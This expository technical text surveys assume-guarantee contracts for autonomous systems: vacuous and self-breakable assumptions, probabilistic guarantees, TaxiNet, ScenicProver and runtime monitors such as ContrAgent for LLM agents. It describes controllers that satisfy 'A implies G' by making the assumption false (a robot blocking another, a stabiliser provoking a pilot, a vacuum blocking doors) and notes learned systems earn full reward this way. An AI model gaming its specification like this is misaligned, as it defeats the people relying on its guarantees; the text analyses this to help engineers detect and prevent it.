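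The extra step turns the circular argument into a proof by induction. Suppose component 1 guarantees M₁ assuming M₂, and component 2 guarantees M₂ assuming M₁, where M₁ and M₂ are safety properties.

1. At the first step, neither assumption has had time to fail, so both guarantees hold.
2. If both guarantees hold through step n, both assumptions hold through step n as well. Both guarantees therefore hold through step n + 1.

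The speed limiter and speedometer pass if the vehicle starts from rest and each device depends only on what the other did one step earlier. The argument fails if somebody switches the limiter on while the vehicle is rolling downhill at 11 m/s, because the limiter's guarantee is then false from the start.

Without the extra step, an engineer could prove any guarantee by also making it the component's assumption. Every vehicle, even one without brakes, satisfies the contract "assuming that the vehicle stops in time, it stops in time."

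The induction also requires each guarantee to concern only what its own component does. In *A Logical View of Composition*, Abadi and Plotkin give the example of two programs that each have a counter. Each program guarantees that its counter never decreases if the other's never does. It follows that neither counter ever decreases, provided that only its own program writes to it. If both contracts were about the same counter, each would read "this counter never decreases if this counter never decreases", which is true of any program. The exclusion clauses in an assumption register are therefore premises of the composition rule. Abadi and Lamport needed a similar clause when they joined two message queues into a longer one. Their description of the long queue allowed only one part to change its outputs at a time, but the contracts of the two short queues did not rule out simultaneous changes.

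For liveness properties, the usual solution is to avoid circular dependencies between promises. Filippidis and Murray (2018), in *Layering Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design*, describe a building with remotely controlled doors. The door controller promises to eventually open a door for anyone who has swiped a card and is standing in front of the camera. People can do both without relying on any promise, and they walk through when the door opens. The promises therefore form a chain that starts with one that depends on no other. Filippidis and Murray's algorithm splits a system specification into component contracts that always have this structure. They also mention a rule by McMillan that allows some circular dependencies, provided that a step in the circle takes time. But that rule needs a model of the finished implementation, which designers don't have while they are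 still writing contracts.

An engineer can check existing contracts by drawing an arrow from each "eventually" promise to the promises it relies on. If the arrows form a loop, some component in the loop has to act without waiting for the others. At the narrow gate, for example, the vehicle from the north could always go first.

### Assumptions that no run can meet

If no behaviour satisfies a contract's assumption A, any guarantee follows from it. This was the case for the vehicle whose contract assumed both a report at 20 m and a sensor range of 12 m. A solver can detect the problem by searching for a behaviour that satisfies A and finding none. But a contract can pass this compatibility check and still be worthless.

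For example, suppose the component consists of the controller and the speed limiter. To simplify the algebra, an engineer assumes that the vehicle is travelling at exactly 10 m/s when the sensor reports the obstacle. The supplier later lowers the speed limit to 8 m/s. Many behaviours still satisfy A, but the component can no longer produce any of them. M ∩ A is now empty, so M ∩ A ⊆ G holds for every G. When the engineer reruns the proof, it succeeds whether or not the vehicle can brake.

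Three further tests, known as vacuity checks, catch such cases:

- Replace the guarantee with something impossible, such as "the vehicle is both moving and standing still", and rerun the proof. If it succeeds, M ∩ A is empty.
- Ask the tool for a run in which the assumption holds, an obstacle appears, the sensor reports it and the controller brakes. If there is none, the contract may hold only because its runs contain no obstacles.
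- Damage the model on purpose, for instance by deleting the brake command, and rerun the proof. If it still succeeds, the guarantee does not depend on braking.

Each check costs about as much as one more run of the tool. The first would have exposed the SP1 theorem with contradictory hypotheses.

Even if some runs satisfy an assumption, the environment may be unable to enforce it. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, consider a system that must keep its output on until an input signal arrives. No system can guarantee this, because the specification requires the signal to arrive and it might never do so. Assuming that the signal eventually arrives makes the specification achievable. So does assuming that the output is eventually on, because the system can make that assumption false by keeping its output off for ever. Chatterjee and colleagues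 therefore require an assumption to be realizable for the environment, meaning that some environment can satisfy it whatever the system does.

In reactive synthesis, a tool receives A and G and constructs a component that implements them. If the tool reports that no such component exists, the designer is tempted to add convenient assumptions until one does. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) warns of assumptions that serve mainly to make a controller possible rather than to describe the real environment. Chatterjee and colleagues met this problem in hardware design. Their device had to grant every request eventually but withhold grants for one step after each "cancel" signal, which is impossible if the environment cancels all the time. Assuming that nobody ever cancels makes the device possible, and an environment could satisfy that assumption, so the assumption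 passes every check described so far. But the tool could then build a device that ignores the cancel signal. Only somebody who knows how people will use the device can tell that the assumption is wrong.

### A component that breaks its own assumption

After an emergency stop, the delivery vehicle stands 5 m from the obstacle, and a lorry could run into it from behind. Suppose an engineer therefore assumes that nothing is ever within 3 m behind the vehicle. Under this assumption, the contract requires the vehicle to avoid touching anything and eventually continue along its route. The obstacle blocks the route and may never move, so no controller should be able to guarantee both.

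But a van is parked 8 m behind the vehicle. If the controller reverses more than 5 m, the van is less than 3 m away and the assumption is false. From then on, the contract permits anything, including reversing into the van, so the proof that the controller implements its contract is still valid.

Abadi and Lamport's extra step does not prevent this, because the vehicle touches nothing until after the assumption has failed. Their argument that a component cannot predict such a failure does not apply here, because the gap between the vehicle and the van depends on both of them, so the controller can cause the failure itself.

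A programmer is unlikely to write such a controller, but a synthesis tool may well produce one. The tool treats the problem as a game between the system and its environment, and searches for a strategy that makes "A implies G" true whatever the environment does. Filippidis and Murray point out that this formula is equivalent to "not G implies not A", so it does not distinguish a requirement on the component from a requirement on the environment.

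Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) make the incentive explicit in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* by scoring the four possible outcomes. Only the order of the scores within each column matters.

| Outcome | Score under "A implies G" | Score if the guarantee always counts | Score if cooperation counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds, G holds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A fails, G holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
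| A holds, G fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A fails, G fails | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first column, breaking the assumption satisfies the contract as fully as meeting the guarantee does, and it is often easier. This is also true of controllers that are trained instead of synthesized, since a learning system rewarded whenever "A implies G" holds earns the full reward by making A false.

Synthesis tools do produce such controllers. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) gave the tool slugs a maze of six cells with two robots. The first robot had to keep visiting two corners, on the assumption that the second would keep visiting the other two. Both had to pass through the same two middle cells, so a sensible strategy is to wait until the other robot moves out of the way. In the strategy that slugs produced, the first robot instead moves into one of the second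 robot's corners as soon as it can and stays there forever. If the second robot does not set off at once, the first parks in the middle passage and blocks it. Either way, the second robot cannot complete its rounds, so the assumption is false and the first robot no longer has to visit its own corners.

The environment can also include people. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) describes a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to the pilot's commands and guarantees a smooth flight if the pilot's inputs are well behaved. The pilot responds to the forces on the aircraft, including those the stabiliser adds. The stabiliser could therefore satisfy its specification by provoking the pilot into erratic inputs.

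### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy to adopt is the strict reading of "A implies G", which tools already apply for GR(1), the restricted temporal language that Pacti also uses. Under this reading, the system must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. Bloem and colleagues (2014) give the example of a system that must grant every request in the next step. It assumes that requests keep coming and that the environment never repeats a request before receiving a grant. If the system never grants anything, these assumptions cannot both hold after the first request, so "A implies G" is satisfied. The strict reading rules this out, because the system breaks its guarantee one step after the first request, while the environment's safety assumption still holds. But if the system only has to grant each request eventually, no single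 step breaks the guarantee, and the system can again satisfy the contract by never granting anything.

Chatterjee and colleagues change the specification instead. They require that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption unaided. This rules out the assumption about requests, because the environment cannot keep sending requests without grants. Given a specification that no system can meet, their algorithm constructs an assumption with two parts. The first forbids certain moves by the environment, and the algorithm finds the smallest suitable set in polynomial time. The second lists moves that the environment must keep making if it keeps having the opportunity. Finding the smallest such list is NP-hard, but for simple liveness goals, finding a list from which no move can be dropped takes only polynomial time.

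There may also be no weakest assumption, although a fixed component always has one. Chatterjee and colleagues show this with a system that must either keep its output on until signal 1 arrives or keep it off until signal 2 arrives. Assuming that signal 1 eventually arrives is enough, and so is assuming that signal 2 does. But assuming only that at least one of them arrives is not enough, because the system must choose its output before it has information about which one will.

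The requirement is too strict for the maze. The second robot cannot guarantee that it will reach its corners whatever the first one does, so the natural assumption fails the test even though a good controller exists. Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption and restrict the controller so that, at every point in a run, the environment still has some way to satisfy its liveness assumptions. A strategy with this property is called non-conflicting. For the maze, their algorithm finds the sensible strategy, in which the first robot waits.

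A designer cannot ensure non-conflictingness by adding a clause to the specification, because a clause describes what happens in a single run, whereas non-conflictingness concerns what could still happen. Majumdar and colleagues therefore had to add a fourth nested loop to the usual algorithm, which computes sets of states in three, repeating each until its result stops changing. The worst-case running time still grows with the square of the number of states. The method relies on the environment to use the opportunity it is given. It reports failure when every winning strategy blocks the environment, which is useful for the designer to know.

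Non-conflictingness gives little guidance on what a controller should do once an assumption has failed for other reasons. Bloem and colleagues (2014) give the example of an air traffic system built for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. If 100 or more arrive at once, "A implies G" allows the system to serve none of them. They argue that a synthesised system should be correct, keep its guarantees as far as possible when assumptions fail, keep trying when success is not certain, and help the environment to meet the assumptions. They found that every existing method fell short on at least one of these four goals.

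The 2015 paper on cooperative synthesis addresses all four. It ranks controllers by what they can enforce and what they leave possible, and reduces 128 combinations of these properties to 15 distinct levels. The synthesised controller always works at the highest level it can reach, and moves up if the environment helps. Synthesis time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. This is no worse than ordinary synthesis from full temporal logic, but it loses the speed that leads engineers to choose GR(1).

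Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, look for a faster way to combine cooperation with good behaviour after a failure. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that must keep visiting every room, assuming that every door keeps opening. It could meet this contract by blocking a door for ever, because the assumption would then be false. The robot should not do this, and if a door stays shut for other reasons, it should still clean the rooms it can reach. Combining earlier methods to build a single strategy that meets these requirements takes doubly exponential time. Krishna and colleagues instead compute one non-blocking strategy for each subset of the doors, and the robot learns during operation which doors keep opening and chooses a strategy accordingly. Ten doors require 1,024 strategies, but their program finished on problems where the combined method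 ran out of time. In all their tests, the choice of strategy settled within a few hundred steps.

The proof that the choice settles makes two assumptions of its own about the environment. Which doors keep opening must not depend on how the robot moves, as long as it does not block any, and there must be a limit on how long each of these doors stays shut. The first assumption is an absence-of-feedback clause, and it would fail in a flat where people close a door whenever they hear the robot coming.

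### Checking for assumptions that a controller can break

The trick of replacing the guarantee with something impossible also works for synthesis. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) uses it in software that builds robot controllers with slugs, the tool from the maze experiment. The check keeps the assumptions, removes all restrictions on the system and gives it a goal it cannot reach. If slugs still finds a winning strategy from some state the environment can reach, that strategy can win only by forcing the environment to break an assumption. The check also identifies which assumptions are responsible and whether the problem exists from the start or arises only later.

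An assumption can fail this check even when a particular controller is harmless, as with the sensible strategy in the maze. Conner and colleagues therefore treat a failure as a warning, and also audit each finished controller for deadlocks and for loops from which it can no longer reach its goal. They tried several ways of specifying retries after a failed action, in six comparisons that included a quadcopter. One version, which assumed that repeated attempts have fair outcomes and kept a record of unfinished actions, could produce controllers that met the specification but entered loops from which they could not reach their goal. The software does not build a controller if the audit confirms a fault of this kind.

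The same checks are useful when a program changes the specification. *INPROVF* (2025) uses language models to repair robot controllers after the environment has violated an assumption. A test that checks only whether a controller exists for the new specification will also accept a repair that lets the controller satisfy that specification by breaking an assumption.

The check helps the engineer reword the delivery vehicle's assumption. The original, "There is never anything within 3 m behind the vehicle", restricts a distance that the vehicle can change. The engineer could instead assume that nothing behind the vehicle moves towards it once the gap is less than 3 m. The parked van satisfies this assumption however far the vehicle reverses, so reversing into the van now breaks the guarantee. Under the new assumption, the synthesis tool reports that no controller can guarantee that the vehicle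 continues along its route. The engineer then has to assume that the obstacle eventually moves, or drop the guarantee that the vehicle continues.

A controller can also break its own assumption without searching for loopholes. The emergency braking contract that Narter and colleagues computed for a supervisor assumes that the obstacle is never closer than 1.5 m, but requires only that the car keep 1 m away. If a stationary obstacle is 5 m ahead, the car may travel at 4 m/s, and one second later the obstacle is 1 m away. The assumption is then false, so the contract does not restrict the next command. The proof does not reveal this because they treat the measured distance as an input, with no equation linking it to the car's speed.

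A larger margin would not be enough, because the car's contract allows it to creep forward at up to 0.5 m/s even when the command is zero. The car would also have to guarantee that it stands still on a zero command. If the supervisor then commanded at most (d − 2) m/s at a distance of d metres, and zero below 2 m, the car could not get closer than 1.5 m to a stationary obstacle.

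## Assumptions that hold only with some probability

The delivery vehicle's contract assumes that the sensor reports every obstacle at 20 m. No supplier of a camera with a neural network can promise this, because the network will eventually miss an obstacle. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, give two reasons why such components need probabilities. First, the same vehicle position can produce many different images, depending on light, weather and temporary camera faults. Second, a network trained on a finite set of images misreads some of the images it receives, and nobody has a formula that predicts which ones.

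Assumptions about people raise a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for every behaviour in the set. This works for pedestrians who approach at up to 1.5 m/s, but fails if the set includes a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 8 m ahead, because no controller can stop the vehicle in time. An engineer who leaves that behaviour out needs to know how often people do it.

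A probabilistic contract adds a probability distribution over runs and a number p to the pair (A, G). The distribution describes how often the component meets each situation, such as the share of encounters that happen in rain. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) counts a run as satisfying the contract if "A implies G" is true of it, and uses p as a lower bound on the probability of such runs. The distribution is itself an assumption, which an operator can violate by moving a vehicle to a foggier town.

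### How broken assumptions raise the score

Suppose a tester records 1,000 encounters. The assumption holds in 600 of them, and the vehicle stops in time in 570 of those, or 95%. "A implies G" is true in these 570 encounters and in the 400 where the assumption failed, so the contract holds in 97% of encounters. But the vehicle may have crashed in all 400, in which case it stopped in time in only 57% of encounters.

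In general,

P(A implies G) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(G given A)),

so the score rises as the assumption becomes rarer. If the assumption held in only 100 of the 1,000 encounters, the same 95% would produce a score of 99.5%. A developer could reach it by adding a clause that is seldom true. This is a gradual version of the vacuous contract, in which the assumption never holds and the score is 100%.

It is better to report P(A) = 60% and P(G given A) = 95% separately. Their product, 57%, is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle stops in time, whatever happens when the assumption fails. Reporting them separately also shows who can improve each figure. The vehicle's developer can raise the 95%, and the operator can raise the 60% by running the vehicle on better routes and in better weather.

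### Combining failure rates

Suppose the perception unit reports too late in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the brakes are too weak in 1 of 100,000. The vehicle stops in time if neither happens. The probability that at least one happens is at most the sum of the two rates, 1.1 in 10,000. This limit, called the union bound, holds however the two failures are related, because adding the rates counts encounters with both failures twice and never misses a failure. Assuming independence would lower the figure by one in a billion.

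However, both rates must refer to the same encounters. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that when engineers combine a component's probabilistic guarantee with others, they must keep its assumptions about inputs and statistics. If the brake supplier measured its rate only on dry roads, the sum of 1.1 in 10,000 does not apply to encounters in the rain.

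Independence matters much more for backups. Suppose the vehicle brakes if either its camera or its laser sensor reports an obstacle. The camera misses 1 obstacle in 10,000, and the laser sensor misses 1 in 100,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle once in a billion encounters. Dalrymple and colleagues multiply failure probabilities in the same way for redundant components, and note that this requires independence.

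Fog can make these failures dependent. Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 happens in fog, where the camera misses 5% of obstacles and the laser misses 0.5%. Fog then accounts for half of each sensor's overall failure rate, which is consistent with the stated rates. But even if the sensors fail independently within the fog, both miss an obstacle in 0.025% of foggy encounters, or about 1 in 4 million of all encounters. This is 250 times the rate found by multiplying the two overall rates. Without knowledge of shared causes, the engineer can claim only the better sensor's rate, 1 in 100,000.

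### Small errors over many steps

A vehicle has to be safe many times in a row. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps relative to a world model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This follows because the model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε and, if it was right then, is right at the second with probability at least 1 − ε. It is therefore right at both with probability at least (1 − ε)², and each further step multiplies this bound by another 1 − ε.

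If ε is one in a million and n is a million, the lower bound on the probability of safety is about 37%. A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours of driving. For a bound of 99% over the same period, ε would have to be about one in 100 million. The real probability of safety may be much higher than the bound, since an error in the model may do no harm at the moment it occurs.

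The derivation holds only if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step, given that no error has occurred so far. An overall error rate is not enough. For example, if a fault strikes exactly once in every million steps, at a random moment, each step has a one-in-a-million chance of error, yet the system never completes a million steps without one. If the engineer knows only the rate for each step taken by itself, the union bound gives 1 − nε, which is zero in this example.

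### TaxiNet: deriving an assumption and estimating how often it fails

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The network uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle of its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35° of its direction.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) treats the controller and the aircraft's motion as the component, and the camera and network as its environment. It computes the weakest assumption with an adapted version of the 2002 algorithm. The network sets its estimates but not the aircraft's true position, so the adapted algorithm also propagates errors backwards through changes of position. The computation uses no information about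 the network, so the result applies to any network.

The assumptions were much smaller than the component. In the coarsest model, the component had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 303 possible estimates, the component had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the computation took 82 seconds. The method also shows which errors are harmless. For example, if the aircraft is far to the right and pointing right, the network may report that it is in the middle and pointing right, or far to the right and pointing straight ahead, because the controller turns left in each case.

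Nobody can prove that TaxiNet meets such an assumption, so the researchers estimated how often the network would violate it, using its results on 11,108 images from Boeing. They used a version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates, because an aircraft in operation may have no other source for its position. The probability of a violation approached 1 as the taxiing time grew, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. A violation does not mean that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, because an assumption that cannot refer to the true position also forbids some harmless estimates. The result is therefore an estimate of how often a monitor based on the assumption would interrupt the aircraft.

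To calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, *Closed-loop Analysis* replaces the camera and network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true state of the aircraft. For example, of 7,035 images in which the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network classified 4,748 (67.5%) correctly and most of the others as pointing left. The program PRISM combines the table with models of the controller and the aircraft to compute the probability of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps.

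Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to err. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it gives up after several rejections in a row. In the data, 82.1% of images passed, and on these the network's accuracy on heading was 76%, up from 70% without the check. The check lowered the computed probability of leaving the taxiway.

The table is reliable only if the images are representative and conditions do not change after the developers collect them. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) show the problem with using one table for different conditions. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They computed the worst-case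 probability that an aircraft strays too far from the line in 40 steps, assuming a probability of at least 90% that it starts on the line and pointing straight ahead.

| Lighting | Worst-case probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Pooled data | 30.7% |

The pooled calculation treats the lighting as if it were drawn afresh at every step, but an aircraft that starts taxiing in the dark usually stays in the dark for all its steps. The pooled figure of 30.7% is ten times too high for an airport that uses the system only by day, and far too low for one that uses it at night. Stating "the taxiway is bright" as an explicit assumption separates the two cases, and the airport can then measure how often the assumption holds.

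Watson and colleagues also prove a bound for any number of stretches of taxiing, k, with the lighting conditions in any order. If the probability of an error in each stretch is at most ε, the probability of at least one error in k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound of the same form, but Watson and colleagues also state what makes ε valid for every stretch. The engineer must find a condition on the aircraft's likely positions that holds at the start and again after each stretch without an error. This condition is necessary because the probability of an error depends on where the aircraft starts. In bright light, an aircraft that probably starts at the far right has a worst-case error probability of 21.5%, compared with 3.0% from the centre.

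### What evidence could support a value of ε

If n independent trials produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure, and showing that ε is below one in a million takes about 3 million steps without one. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a car drives a million miles without a safety driver intervening, one can conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. That is fairly weak evidence, because a car with a rate of exactly one per million miles would pass the test 37% of the time. They also warn that the conclusion may stop being true if other drivers become more aggressive as they get used to autonomous cars.

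A test for ε must also compare the model's prediction with what happened at each step, because ε is the probability that the model is wrong. A collision-free log is not enough, since the model can be wrong without causing a collision. The steps also have to be independent. Three million video frames from a hundred drives may contain only a hundred different combinations of weather, light and street.

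Averages can hide failures even when there is plenty of data. Suppose a network detects 99.9% of obstacles between 15 and 25 m away. It may detect nearly all of them at 15 m but noticeably fewer at 25 m, where early detection matters most. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) estimate how detection changes within each range of distances. They then replace each single probability with an interval that allows for both this variation and the limited sample. They prove that, with high probability, the resulting model does not overstate safety. They tested the method on automatic braking with the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA. Simpler methods overstated safety in these tests, while theirs did not.

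Another technique, conformal prediction, uses errors measured on examples held out of training to set a limit that new errors should exceed only with a stated frequency. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets this limit vary with the system's state, so that large errors in one situation need not raise the limit in others. The stated frequency applies only if new situations resemble those in the held-out examples.

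Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, measure how likely a new environment is to satisfy the assumptions used in verification. Their method first uses data from one environment to build a model whose probabilities are intervals. A model checker then verifies that every system within those intervals is safe with probability at least 1 − β. Before deployment in a new environment, the engineer collects fresh data there and computes the probability, 1 − γ, that the new environment's true probabilities lie within the intervals. The engineer can then conclude, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system is safe there with probability at least 1 − β.

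This separates the evidence for the assumption from the evidence for the guarantee, as with P(A) and P(G given A). For the delivery vehicle, moving to a foggier town would lower 1 − γ and leave 1 − β unchanged. In experiments with a simulated car that estimates its position from images, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from altered ones. γ also depends on what the engineer believed about the new environment before collecting the data, especially when the sample is small.

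### ScenicProver: combining tests, proofs and assumptions

Real systems contain some parts that an engineer can prove correct, some that can only be tested, and some that come with a manufacturer's data sheet. ScenicProver, released in November 2025, combines all three kinds of evidence. Its users describe the environment in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes, and attach contracts to the components. Each contract then receives a lower bound on its probability, together with a confidence in that bound, in one of three ways:

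- For a test, the tool runs a fixed number of simulations, counts the successes and computes the bound with a standard statistical formula.
- For a proof, the proof checker Lean confirms that the contract always holds, so the probability is 1.
- For an assumption, the user enters the probability and confidence, for instance from a manufacturer's specification.

Pacti then computes the combined contracts, and the user supplies a Lean proof where Pacti cannot show that one contract refines another. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, the tool gives their composition a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, by the union bound again. The tool multiplies the confidences, which requires the pieces of evidence to be independent. This requirement matters little in practice. Multiplying two confidences of 99.9% gives about 99.8%, and adding the two 0.1% risks of a misleading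 result gives a total risk of at most 0.2%, which is about the same confidence without assuming independence.

Vin and colleagues tested the tool on a simulated car that must stay more than 5 m behind the car in front. The simulated car has three distance sensors and uses the median of their readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees an accuracy of 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide, the laser's manufacturer guarantees the same accuracy when there is no rain or snow, and the camera has no guarantee. If any two readings are within 0.1 m of the true distance, so is the median. A proof therefore covers all situations in which both manufacturers' conditions hold, about 35% of the total, and the tool can run all its simulations on the other 65%. An operation called weak merge joins the proved and tested parts into one contract.

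The table compares this with testing perception in all situations. Each approach had 8 hours of simulation.

| | Tests for all situations | Proof for 35%, tests for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid simulations | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Failures of perception | 220 | 197 |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Assumed lower bound for the brakes | 99% | 99% |
| Lower bound for the whole car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

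Both results for the whole car have a confidence of 99.8%. With the proof, the tool got a better result in 15 minutes than the other approach did in 8 hours.

Most of this improvement comes from the manufacturers' guarantees, which the tool treats as certain, but the test results give some reason to doubt them. If perception never failed in the 35% of situations and failed in 5.4% of the others, as in the second column, it should have failed in about 3.5% of runs when all situations were tested. It failed in 6.1%, and the difference is too large to be chance. Either the simulated sensors sometimes failed to meet their guarantees under the manufacturers' own conditions, or the two sets of tests covered different mixtures of situations.

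The 94.59% also measures "A implies G" as a whole. The contract for the whole car assumes, among other things, that it starts from a standstill, that neither car exceeds 5.4 m/s, and that the car in front does not brake harder than a certain rate. If the car in front does brake harder, the run counts as a success even if the two cars collide. ScenicProver counts violated assumptions separately in its tests, and found none for the perception contract. But its published argument for the whole car does not include how often the top-level assumptions hold, so readers cannot use it to calculate how often the car would keep its distance in ordinary traffic.

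In a second case study, a drone flies along a wall in the wind and must stay at least 1 m from the wall and the floor. It finds its position by satellite and by a camera combined with motion sensors. The contracts assume that both methods are accurate to 0.3 m if satellite reception is good and the wind is at most 6 m/s, and that the drone follows its commands closely enough within separate wind limits. All these conditions held in 53% of scenes, so the tool simulated only the other 47%. After 8 hours, the lower bound was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing alone, both with 99.9% confidence.

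No simulation of the drone failed in either approach, so the bounds differ only because of the number of scenes counted. Testing alone covered 1,752 scenes. The combined approach simulated 1,738 and counted another 1,980 as successes because of the proof. Those extra scenes are good evidence only if the assumptions about the sensors and the drone's response to commands are right.

Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the proofs for the car by hand, while Claude Code wrote those for the similarly complex drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts and Lean checks the proofs, so Claude Code cannot substitute an easier theorem. Good figures for the sensors and the wind are harder to obtain than the proofs. The test results also apply only to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future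 work. An operator relying on the drone's guarantee must also find out whether reception is good and the wind is light enough on the day of the flight, for example with a monitor that reports a confidence level for these conditions.

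## Checking assumptions while the system runs

The drone's guarantee depends on good satellite reception and light wind, and no test before take-off can show that both will last until landing. A monitor is a program that observes a running system and reports whether a stated condition holds. If it reports a broken assumption early enough, the system can switch to a behaviour that does not need that assumption. Giannakopoulou and colleagues suggested in 2002 that their computed assumptions could serve as monitors, because a mission has to survive even when its environment behaves in a way nobody assumed.

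### From a clause to an alarm

To build a monitor, an engineer chooses signals that the system can observe, turns the clause into a calculation on those signals, and decides how much evidence justifies a verdict and how the system responds. For the clause "the vehicle never exceeds 10 m/s", the signal could be the wheel speed. If that measurement can be wrong by 0.2 m/s, the calculation has to compare it with 9.8 m/s. The engineer might raise an alarm after a single higher reading and have the alarm cut power to the motor.

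The clause about detection range is harder to monitor, because an obstacle that the sensor misses produces no signal. If the sensor first reports a parked car at 12 m, the clause was false, but the vehicle can no longer stop in time. The engineer therefore needs an indirect check that can detect the problem earlier. For example, the vehicle could carry a map of lamp posts and check whether the sensor reports each one by the time it is 20 m away. This check itself assumes that any fog or dirt that hides a pedestrian also hides a lamp post.

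Some assumptions are easy to check because they concern only the data a program receives. Zech and David (2026), in *Model-Driven Data Contracts for Digital Twin Services*, propose contracts for digital twins, which are computer models that follow a physical system through live data. In their example, a program forecasts a building's energy use with at least 95% accuracy. It assumes that the occupancy data are at most 5 minutes old and at least 90% complete over the last 15 minutes, and that the weather data are at most 15 minutes old. A monitor can check these assumptions using time stamps. Zech and David argue that such checks are often missing because the people who know what a model assumes don't run the sensors.

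### What a finite record can settle

A clause usually describes a whole run, but a monitor has only the record so far. Runtime verification, the field concerned with checking running systems against formal specifications, therefore uses four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example from a delivery trip |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | Every continuation satisfies the clause | "The vehicle reaches the depot", after it has arrived |
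| Currently satisfied | The clause would hold if the run ended now, but a continuation could break it | "The speed never exceeds 10 m/s", while it has not |
| Currently violated | The clause would fail if the run ended now, but a continuation could still satisfy it | "The vehicle reaches the depot", while it is on its way |
| Permanently violated | Every continuation violates the clause | "The speed never exceeds 10 m/s", after a moment at 11 m/s |

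A safety clause remains undecided until it is violated or the run ends. A liveness clause such as "every obstacle report is followed by a brake command" can switch between currently satisfied and currently violated throughout the run. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety clause. If the command must follow within 0.5 s, the monitor can report a permanent violation as soon as that time passes without one.

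### Who answers for a failure

Suppose the vehicle hits an obstacle. If the log shows a brake command after 0.4 s and a deceleration of 3 m/s², the assumption about braking was false, and the operator has to explain why the vehicle was on a wet road. If the log shows a brake command after 1.2 s and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the controller braked too late, and its supplier is responsible. A monitor that checks only whether the vehicle stopped in time would report the same failure in both cases.

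*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies this distinction in ContrAgent, a monitor for AI agents that act through software tools. ContrAgent tracks the assumption and the guarantee separately and gives each contract one of three values. A contract is idle once its assumption is permanently violated, failed if its guarantee is permanently violated but its assumption is not, and active otherwise.

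This rule can excuse a real violation when ContrAgent evaluates a finished run. Suppose an agent pays an excessive refund in its third step, and another service breaks the assumption in the ninth step by returning invalid data. The final value is idle because the assumption fails for the run as a whole, even though the agent broke its guarantee first. Xiao and colleagues prove that checking a safety guarantee during the run gives the same result as checking it afterwards, but only if the finished run satisfies the assumption. If a log records when each verdict became permanent, an investigator can avoid this problem by applying Abadi and Lamport's stricter rule, under which a component may break its guarantee only after its environment has broken the assumption.

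### An alarm that comes too late

The vehicle's contract assumes that the road allows a deceleration of 5 m/s². The vehicle can measure the deceleration the road allows accurately while it brakes, but by then only 15 m remain. On a wet road that allows 3 m/s², it needs 16.7 m to stop, so even an instant alarm does not prevent the collision. The monitor therefore has to use earlier, less reliable signals.

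| Signal | When it is available | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measured deceleration | During hard braking | Nothing about the grip, but it is too late to act |
| Wheel slip | Whenever the motor or brakes load the tyres | Wheels that hold at 1 m/s² may still slide at 5 m/s² |
| Short test stop | At the start of the route | The grip of other streets, or after a shower |
| Rain sensor | As soon as it rains | How slippery this road is; ice, oil and wet leaves |

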